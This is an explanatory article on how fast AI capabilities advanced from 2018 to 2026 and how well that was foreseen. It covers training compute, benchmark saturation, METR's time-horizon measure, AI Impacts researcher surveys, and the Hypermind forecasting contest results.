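# The pace of AI progress since 2018 and how well it was foreseen

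## What "pace" means and how a forecast is judged

The pace of AI progress is the speed at which AI systems gain new abilities. Researchers have tried to predict it since the field began in the 1950s. Since 2018, when the first large survey of AI researchers appeared in print, they have left a long record of dated forecasts, including survey answers, contest entries, statements by company leaders and extrapolations from trends. Many researchers now say that abilities they expected to take a decade or more arrived within a few years. Checking that claim takes care because "progress" can mean several things and a forecaster who reasoned well can still be badly surprised.

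### What people forecast

Some forecasts concern capability, meaning what AI systems can do, such as write a working program or prove a theorem. Others concern effects on society, such as jobs lost or medicines found. Still others concern how institutions respond, including governments, courts, universities and AI companies. A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, says much confusion comes from mixing AI capabilities with their consequences. A capability first exists inside the company that developed it, then reaches widely used products, and later may measurably change productivity, labour markets or national security. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, can be slow. In American factories,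 productivity gains came two to four decades after the first electric motors. Software can spread faster; the chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 may therefore both be correct.

Institutions work on yet another timescale. The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts write to keep governments up to date on AI, first appeared in January 2025 and was meant to be annual. Two updates followed that autumn because, according to Sarma and colleagues, capabilities had advanced too quickly for a yearly report.

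### Training compute, benchmarks and saturation

Modern AI systems learn from examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Training compute is the number of calculations that computers perform while a system learns. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that training compute has grown about fivefold a year for the models that use the most. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. Better methods have also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of roughly two to six each year. Together, these rates make each year's largest run equivalent to 10 to 30 of the previous year's.

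Compute is an input that depends on money, chips and electricity, so forecasters can project it with some confidence. The capabilities that will result from it are much harder to predict.

Researchers measure the output with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for comparing AI systems. The score is usually the percentage solved. A well-known benchmark is MMLU, introduced in 2020, which tests expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. Sarma and colleagues report that the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% when the test was new, against roughly 90% for human experts. By 2023 its successor GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Many leading models then scored within a few points of each other in the high 80s, so the test was of little use for comparing them. This is called saturation, and leading benchmarks often reach it within two years of release.

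Saturation makes it hard to read the pace of progress from a chart. A percentage cannot rise above 100, so the curve flattens near the top whether or not the systems are still improving. A high score can also mislead if the model saw the questions during training. When researchers hid an answer option in MMLU questions, GPT-4 supplied the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen parts of the test before.

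### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that avoids the ceiling of 100%, called the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. The paper comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems.

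METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure in detail. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and uses an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times as the task's length. An AI system then tries each task, normally six times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so the researchers fit a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

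In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox says that fixing a simple bug takes a few minutes and building a complete software library from scratch takes about eight hours.

People often misread the time horizon. It describes how hard a task is by how long a human would take, and an AI system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less time. The human is assumed to be new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and an employee who knows the code would be quicker. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the system does not have even odds on every two-hour task. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Finally, the tasks are mostly software work with clear, checkable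 goals, so the horizon is evidence about a narrow range of capabilities. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace.

The horizon also depends on the chosen success rate. It is several times shorter at 80% than at 50%, but the two have grown at nearly the same speed, with the 80% horizon doubling every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses these figures to derive a rule of thumb that if a system now succeeds at a task half the time, its successors will succeed 80% of the time in about 14 months.

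*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) offers a simple mechanism for why the time horizon keeps climbing when percentage scores level off. Suppose a task has n steps, every step must succeed, and each fails independently with probability ε. The chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task the system finishes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. That is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 138 at 0.5%. A benchmark of single steps would rise only from 99% to 99.5%, while the time horizon would double. Real tasks don't fit this model exactly. If steps failed independently at the same rate everywhere, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly all the two-hour tasks, and it did not. Still, the mechanism explains how two accurate charts of the same systems can look so different.

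### The doubling formula

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its future value follows from one line:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives d as seven months for the whole period since 2019, and possibly four months in 2024.

In December 2025 METR estimated a 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic. Take five hours as H₀ and look twelve months ahead:

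| Doubling time | Calculation | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 × 2^(12/7) | about 16 hours | about 54 hours |
| 4 months | 5 × 2^(12/4) | 40 hours | 320 hours |

After one year, one row gives two working days and the other a full week. After two years, they differ by a factor of about six. Someone who knew that growth was exponential and knew the exact starting point could still miss by that much by guessing d wrong. The formula is also only as good as its assumption that d is constant.

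By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. The time horizon has no ceiling in principle, but in practice measuring longer ones requires someone to build and time longer tasks.

### The systems that mark the period

- **June 2018.** The American company OpenAI released GPT-1, a language model, meaning a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
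- **February 2019.** GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI held back the full version for some months for fear of misuse.
- **Mid-2020.** GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its instructions.
- **November 2022.** OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which put a language model behind a simple chat window and brought the technology to the general public.
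- **March 2023.** GPT-4 came close to human experts on MMLU.
- **Late 2024.** OpenAI's o1 opened the period of reasoning models. These write out intermediate steps before they answer, so that extra computing at the time of use buys better answers. By July 2025 such systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.
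- **2025.** Companies built agents: models with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Between 17 November and 11 December, four companies released major new models.
- **February 2026.** Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other. OpenAI described its own, GPT-5.3-Codex, as having been instrumental in creating itself.

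As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. The models' judgment lags behind their other skills. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful.

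### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters often give a single date, usually a median, meaning they think the milestone is equally likely to arrive before or after it. For a group, the median forecast is the middle answer. A median alone is little help in judging how wrong a forecaster was. Suppose two people both give a median of 2035 for a milestone that arrives in 2028. The early arrival is a mild surprise for the one who put a 25% chance on 2028 or earlier, but a serious miss for the one who put the chance at 2%.

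So it is better to judge forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose two people in 2022 were asked whether any AI system would score above 90% on MMLU by the end of 2025. One gave it a 90% chance and the other 20%. Leading models did pass that mark, as Bengio and colleagues report, so the first person scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the second (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. Squaring the gap penalizes confident errors heavily, so a person who had said 1% would have scored 0.98.

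But one question is not enough to judge a forecaster, so researchers look at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes over many questions. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient, because a forecaster who gives the long-run average rate for every question can be well calibrated without telling anyone anything new. Forecasters get better Brier scores if they also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

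One surprise is weak evidence that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of ten unrelated events. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, so a critic who cites only that event can make a good forecaster look bad. Six or more of the ten happening would be much stronger evidence, because a calibrated forecaster would see that less than 1% of the time.

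The arithmetic assumes that the events are unrelated, but AI milestones are closely related. Cheaper computing or a better training method raises scores in mathematics, coding and law at the same time, so ten misses in the same direction may come from one mistaken assumption. People also repeat the forecasts that failed most dramatically and forget the dull ones that were about right. A fair test counts every question in a survey or contest, including those where AI reached the milestone later than forecast.

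Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions may not be well calibrated on distant, vague ones, such as when AI will match human intelligence in general. Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, and if the forecaster revises it, that shows only that they have changed their mind.

Early AI forecasts did not habitually underestimate progress. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but no machine beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources and found that some famous examples of early hype look milder in context, and that by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had learned not to promise too much.

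## What surveys of AI researchers predicted, 2018 to 2024

An earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when they expected high-level machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom defined this as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary worker. The typical respondent gave even odds of it arriving around 2040 to 2050.

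### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first large survey of machine-learning researchers. The survey went out in 2016 to 1,634 people who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them, about one in five, replied. A journal published the paper in 2018. Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that has since repeated the survey three times.

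Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents' combined forecast gave this a 10% chance within nine years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). A smaller group of respondents forecast when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could take over every occupation. Their combined forecast did not reach 50% for 122 years, until 2138. In 2017 Toby Walsh asked a wider range of specialists an almost identical question about high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, so the mid-century date was not specific to machine-learning researchers.

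These group figures come from averaging the respondents' forecasts, not from taking the middle answer. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. If half the respondents gave a milestone a 90% chance by 2040 and the other half gave it 10%, the combined forecast would be 50% by 2040, a forecast that none of them made. A combined date can therefore hide deep disagreement, as it did in this survey. The combined date was 30 years away for respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years away for those who took it in North America. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference.

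### How the milestones turned out

The forecast for 2061 can't be checked yet, but Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones and, separately, about particular occupations, including truck driving. Each milestone was put to a random group of a few dozen respondents. Overall, respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 within ten years. The table shows ten of these milestone and occupation forecasts, with the year in which the combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

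| Milestone | Forecast made in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Late: not achieved by mid-2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Late: not achieved by mid-2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent person with no training in translation | 2024 | Probably by 2024, but with no agreed date |
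| Write simple, readable Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2023 |
| Automate truck driving | 2027 | Open: driverless freight on limited routes since 2025 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Largely achieved in 2026 |

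The outcomes for poker, Python, essays, laundry and Angry Birds follow the writer Scott Alexander's grading in *Through a Glass Darkly*, which stops in mid-2023. The Putnam entry uses a result from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, compared with 90 for the best human entrant.

Language and coding abilities arrived sooner than researchers expected, but the popular claim that abilities thought to be a decade away arrived within a few years overstates the gap. Respondents in 2016 expected essay-writing to take almost ten years, and it took about seven. They expected simple programming to take eight years, and it took about five. Most forecasters would be content with errors of this size.

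Survey respondents greatly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. They expected AI to reach the Putnam competition milestone in 34 years, but it took about nine. They expected the research mathematics milestone in 43 years, and within about ten AI had solved famous open problems. That milestone also required the system to work routinely and to think up the theorems itself, and in 2026 mathematicians still chose many of the problems and steered some of the work. Even if AI took another few years to meet these requirements, the forecast would still be decades too late.

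The claim is wrong for physical skills. By 2024 robots could fold laundry in demonstrations, but not as fast as a shop employee, as the milestone requires. Truck driving was not predicted until 2027. Companies have put driverless trucks on particular routes, but this is well short of doing the whole job better and more cheaply than human drivers.

### The difficulty of grading them

Alexander judged the 2016 experts' forecasts "just right". By his count, AI had reached six milestones earlier than expected, while six had come late or were overdue, so the forecasts were not consistently too early or too late. The experts had also given 90% confidence ranges, and only the Angry Birds milestone had fallen outside its range. Few journalists or teachers in 2016 would have predicted that AI would write passable history essays seven years later.

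This praise depends partly on which figures one uses. Alexander gives the 2016 forecast for essays as 2023, which was exactly right, but Grace and colleagues published 2026. They asked each question in two versions and blended the answers, and Alexander evidently used a different summary of the same data. The published medians make the record look less balanced, with experts underestimating AI more often than they overestimated it. Of ten milestones that Alexander counts as achieved, eight came at least a year before the published date. The other two, poker and sorting very long lists of numbers, came about when expected. Four more were overdue by mid-2023: Angry Birds, laundry, the strategy game StarCraft 2, and learning to play Atari games within 20 minutes.

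But a count made before all the forecast dates have passed also overstates how often milestones arrived early. In 2023, a milestone forecast for 2027 could be counted as early but not yet as late. A fair count has to wait until the forecast dates have passed, or at least treat the pending milestones separately.

Graders also disagree about what counts. The essay has to "pass plagiarism detectors", but respondents could not have known what such detectors would look for once chatbots existed. A telephone banking system must not annoy customers more than human staff do. Another milestone requires AI to beat professional game testers on all Atari games. In 2020 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced Agent57, a system that beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual test set, yet Alexander lists the milestone as open. He also lists the StarCraft 2 milestone as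 open. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active human players in 2019 but was not shown to beat the very best half the time.

The word "feasible" also makes the forecasts hard to grade. In the 2023 version of the survey, a task is feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chooses to. No large company has much reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, so graders cannot tell whether AI has yet to win because the task is hard or only because nobody with enough money has tried. Companies attempt commercially valuable tasks such as programming as soon as they look possible, so the dates for those tasks are more trustworthy.

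### The reruns of 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey in summer 2022, using the same wording and inviting authors from the same two conferences. Alexander notes that only about 6% of the respondents had taken part before, so the comparison is between two samples of the field rather than the same people over time. The third survey, in autumn 2023, extended the invitation to authors from six publication venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that widening the pool had no notable effect on opinion.

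| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | High-level machine intelligence, 10% chance | High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year, although GPT-2, GPT-3 and a great deal of investment had arrived in that time. *2022 ai expert survey results*, the organisers' first summary, gave the date as 2059, which they changed to 2060 after correcting the data. The predicted date for full automation of labour became 26 years later than it had been in 2016.

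The 2022 respondents also did much worse than their predecessors on the narrower milestones. By Alexander's grading, nine milestones had come earlier than the 2022 panel expected by mid-2023, and none had come later. Eight of the nine fell outside the panel's 90% confidence range. Some of these had happened before the survey was conducted. The AI Pluribus beat leading poker professionals in 2019, but Grace kept the poker question for consistency, and the median answer was 2027. The median answer for AI writing simple Python programs was 2025, but Alexander dates that milestone to 2021.

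Respondents may have given these answers because they saw an old achievement on a list of future ones and assumed that the question meant something harder. ChatGPT is a cleaner test because it came out about three months after the survey closed. The three judges who settled Alexander's harder cases credited it with five milestones that AI had not reached before. The respondents had put those five between four and ten years away, so the claim that a decade turned into a few years is an understatement for these milestones.

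Still, five of the nine misses came from one product, so they are not independent errors. The 2022 panel could also hardly tell which tasks were close, a more damaging failure because it doesn't depend on the overall speed of progress. Alexander compared the order in which the panel expected AI to reach the milestones with the actual order and found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2. The panel had expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first. Even with the right overall pace, forecasts that get the order wrong would be of limited use to anyone who has to plan.

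The big shift came a year later, in October 2023, after OpenAI had released GPT-4 and several competitors had launched chatbots. The combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The forecasts for individual tasks changed far less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. One of the larger changes, reported by The Decoder, was for an AI-written bestseller, which moved from around 2038 to around 2030.

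The forecast date for AI doing everything moved by 13 years, while the dates for particular tasks moved by one year. If respondents had based the first forecast on the others, the dates should have moved by more similar amounts. The success of chatbots probably changed respondents' general impression of how close human-level AI was, while answers about specific tasks, such as assembling Lego sets and playing Atari games, changed little.

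The date by which the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved later, from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey. Researchers had become more confident that it would arrive by mid-century, but slightly less inclined to expect it very soon.

The 2023 respondents, who had already seen GPT-4, expected nearly all of 39 tasks to be feasible for AI within ten years. The exceptions included wiring a new house (17 years), researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper (19 years) and proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals (22 years). They expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems. AI had solved long-standing open problems within three years.

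A fourth survey followed in late 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up its findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the predicted dates evidently kept getting earlier. Reasoning models had only just appeared at the time and had not yet reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad.

### Is human-level AI always two decades away?

A sceptic could argue that forecasters give these dates out of habit. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" in past predictions, in which forecasters place human-level AI some 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. They caution that this finding comes from a limited set of predictions. Alexander cites a similar saying, Platt's Law, in which the figure is 30 years.

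The surveys fit this pattern poorly. If researchers always named the same distance, the 2022 respondents would have repeated the 45 years of 2016 and answered 2067. They answered 2060, which was 38 years away. The predicted date had barely moved since 2016, as you would expect if researchers had learned nothing that changed their minds. In the 2023 survey it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, which was 24 years away. That distance falls within the range that Sarma and colleagues give, but it is little more than half the distance predicted in 2016.

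The habit shows more clearly in the small milestones. Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts for each one. Forecasters with a fixed date in mind would not have moved it, while those who always said "about six years" would have moved it by six. The median shift was three years. This may explain why accuracy collapsed after 2016. Researchers may say "six years" when a problem seems hard but not hopeless. In 2016 that answer meant 2022, which turned out to be close for several language tasks. In 2022 it meant 2028, which was badly wrong for anything that arrived in the winter of 2022. The 2016 panel's good record may therefore have been partly luck.

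### Two nearly identical questions, seventy years apart

In every survey, respondents placed full automation of labour long after high-level machine intelligence, with a gap of 77 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. Yet the two definitions describe almost the same event. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do, let alone for decades afterwards.

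The organisers randomly assigned each respondent to one of the two questions, so each person could be consistent even though the group was not. In 2016, for example, respondents as a group expected machines to outdo people at every task within 45 years, yet they expected the automation of their own work, AI research, to take between 80 and 124 years, depending on the region where they had studied. Respondents in 2023, asked which existing job would be among the last to be automated, most often named computing and mathematical jobs, and AI has since advanced especially fast in both fields.

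Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several possibilities. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about labour followed a series of questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may bring obstacles to mind. Some people may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may predict when employers will replace their staff, despite the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues, who specialise in forecasting, interpret the question this way when they describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, so survey respondents may well do the same.

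Alexander's simpler explanation is that many respondents had built vision programs or robot arms but had never worked out a view of when machines would do everything, so small changes of wording could shift their answers a lot. The raw answers from 2016 give this some support. The median respondent gave full automation of labour a 10% chance within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 years and a 90% chance within 200 years. Respondents seem to have used these round numbers to mean "far", "very far" and "extremely far".

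A second framing effect appears within each question. Half the respondents estimated years for fixed probabilities ("In how many years will the chance be 50%?"), and the other half estimated probabilities for fixed years ("What is the chance within 20 years?"). Both versions ask for points on the same curve, but in 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. The headline date of 2047 combines these two results, roughly 2040 and 2057, and nobody knows which version gives better forecasts.

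The organisers chose to report high-level machine intelligence as the main result and to keep full automation of labour separate. They acknowledge in their 2022 summary that leaving out the later dates given for full automation biases the headline result. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* instead merges the 2023 survey's answers about tasks with those about occupations. In the merged forecast, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The headline result from the same survey, as reported in newspapers, was a 50% chance by 2047.

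The changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates for judging foresight, because a framing effect that adds decades to an answer in 2022 should add a similar amount in 2023. The answers to both questions moved sharply earlier between those surveys. Even with the wording that produced later dates, the 2023 forecast was 34 years, below the combined 2022 figure of 37.

### Who answered

Some critics distrust the surveys because most of the invited researchers didn't respond. One reader commenting on Grace's online summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that a 15% response rate makes serious bias possible. Researchers who worry little about AI's dangers might never open the survey, and they would probably have answered differently.

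Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation went to about 20,000 people and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few could have known that the survey would ask about the risk of human extinction. The organisers offered payment and sent reminders. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which suggests that few people quit because of the questions about risk. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but nearer 10% for invitation lists of this size, and a comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

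That is a good answer to the charge that worried people inflated the risk figures. It is less relevant to the dates, since someone can expect rapid progress without worrying about it. The best evidence on the dates is that people who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to take part, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. A more representative sample would therefore have given a somewhat earlier date, all else being equal. The journal version of the 2023 study, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups responded at similar rates.

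The imbalance was different in the 2016 survey, where non-respondents had more citations on average than respondents (about 4,500 against 2,700) and more years in the field (11 against nine). Grace and colleagues call the differences small, and neither trait predicted the dates a respondent forecast. Non-response is also a weak explanation for the 13-year shift. The pattern of who responded would have had to change within a single year to include many more people with short timelines, and the comparison between the old and new publication venues shows no sign of this.

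### Researchers who changed their minds in public

The surveys show that researchers' predictions changed overall, but each survey sampled mostly different people. Individual researchers' accounts describe how they experienced changing their minds.

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely. In *The New York Times* on 1 May, he said he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Two days later he posted a new estimate of five to 20 years, adding that he wasn't very confident in it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told a US Senate subcommittee that July that many leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could take a few years or a few decades.

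The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had argued throughout his career that machines were nowhere near human thought. In June 2022 he described in *The Economist* how GPT-3 had confidently answered nonsense questions, and took this as evidence that it wrote fluently without anything like understanding. About a year later, he said in a podcast interview that his core beliefs about the mind were collapsing and that machines might soon eclipse human beings. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had published a blog post titled *The Singularity Is Far* in 2008. In June 2022, some months before ChatGPT, he announced that he was taking a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

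These statements are more credible because the speakers had reasons not to make them. Hofstadter was giving up a position that had made him famous, and Hinton was questioning the benefits of his life's work. The statements also show that even people who knew the methods deeply were surprised. Hinton had helped invent the techniques used in GPT-4, yet by his own account he had expected its successors to take decades longer.

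These statements are much weaker evidence about forecasting than the surveys. Hinton gave his earlier figure of 30 to 50 years from memory in 2023 and had not recorded it as a forecast at the time, and people tend to exaggerate contrasts when they look back. Hofstadter's essay and Aaronson's blog post are dated, but neither the essay nor the post's title gives a probability that could be scored. The new estimates are also hard to score, since Hinton's range ends in 2043.

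A famous researcher who abandons a lifelong view makes news, while a colleague who expected rapid progress all along, or who still expects slow progress, rarely does. LeCun continued to argue through 2023 that language models lacked essential parts of human intelligence. The four people above were also reacting to the same few systems, and some of them to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgments would be. Researchers had felt overtaken by events before 2023, too. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2016 whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of their careers, 67% chose the second half and 10% the first.

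## The forecasting contests of 2021 and 2022 and how they came out

Forecasting contests pay for accurate predictions of results that anyone can check on a fixed date, whereas AI Impacts offered its survey respondents money only for answering. Contestants also assign probabilities across the whole range of possible results, so we can calculate how surprised they should have been by the outcome. Three such contests recorded what skilled forecasters expected of AI in the years just before ChatGPT.

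### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest from the forecasting company Hypermind. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy paid for it. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two further questions were about the computing power countries and organisations would use.

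Each question carried $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years. Steinhardt counted 60 to 70 participants, so the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question per year. *Personal forecasting retrospective*, by a contestant who came 70th, puts the number of contestants in the 2022 round at 146, so many people probably answered only some of the questions. Anyone could enter, although some accounts call the contestants superforecasters.

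Two of the benchmarks test language models. MMLU is the multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. MATH consists of problems from competitions for strong American high-school students, and the solver has to produce the answer instead of picking it from a list. The best model solved about 7% of the MATH problems when the test came out in January 2021. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%, according to *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya 2023). Those scores may make the test look harder than it is, because the students had only an hour for 20 problems and no calculator, and one reader who went through the problems thought many were fairly routine.

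The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 measures how well a system recognises what people are doing with objects in short video clips. The adversarial version of CIFAR-10 measures robustness, meaning how often a system still classifies a small picture correctly after someone has altered it slightly to fool the system.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
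| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Video recognition improved slightly faster than contestants expected and robustness slightly more slowly. Both results were within the crowd's 90% ranges, but those for MATH and MMLU were outside. Ajeya reports that contestants had considered any score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. If the crowd were well calibrated and the four questions unrelated, two or more results would fall outside the 90% ranges only about 5% of the time.

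Contestants had forecast a score of 52% on MATH for June 2025, so AI systems made nearly four years' worth of expected progress in ten months. Even that forecast had seemed too high to Steinhardt, who wrote in 2021 that the top of his own range for 2025 might not have included 50%.

### A result on the closing day

The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. Steinhardt says the Minerva paper came out the day the question closed, while Ajeya says it came out the day before. The best published score until then was about 7%, although the paper mentioned an unpublished result of around 20%.

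If Google had published a week later, the official result for 2022 would have been about 7%. The forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, and the contest would have seemed to show that people expected too much of AI in mathematics. That impression would not have lasted, because the forecasters had predicted 21% for June 2023 and the best score by then was 69.6%. When scores jump like this, the result at a single deadline can be misleading, so it is safer to look at several years of results.

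Another language model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, held the record on MMLU. It had come out three months before the deadline, so the MMLU result did not depend on such a coincidence.

### Whether the forecasters were to blame

Perhaps the contestants were not very good or did not try very hard. The prizes were small, and most professional forecasters have more experience with politics than with AI. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range contestants could enter. One contestant later guessed that wider limits would have given a 40% chance of capturing the MMLU result, but only about a 10% chance of capturing the MATH result.

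Steinhardt had better evidence than these guesses: a low forecast that small prizes and clumsy software can't explain. He had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, who used software without the limits. They forecast the best MATH score in 2026 and gave only about a one in four chance that it would be higher than 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022.

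Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He had thought the crowd's forecasts for MATH were too aggressive, and he considered himself more optimistic about progress than most colleagues. At least one person had told his group that the MATH benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. But no researchers had registered forecasts that could confirm his suspicion, and he later gave less weight to these impressions, which came from hallway conversations.

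### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts on 17 July 2022, giving probabilities for the best MATH and MMLU scores on 30 June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the outcomes. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning that he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was at the 66th percentile. He had slightly overestimated progress in mathematics and slightly underestimated it in general knowledge.

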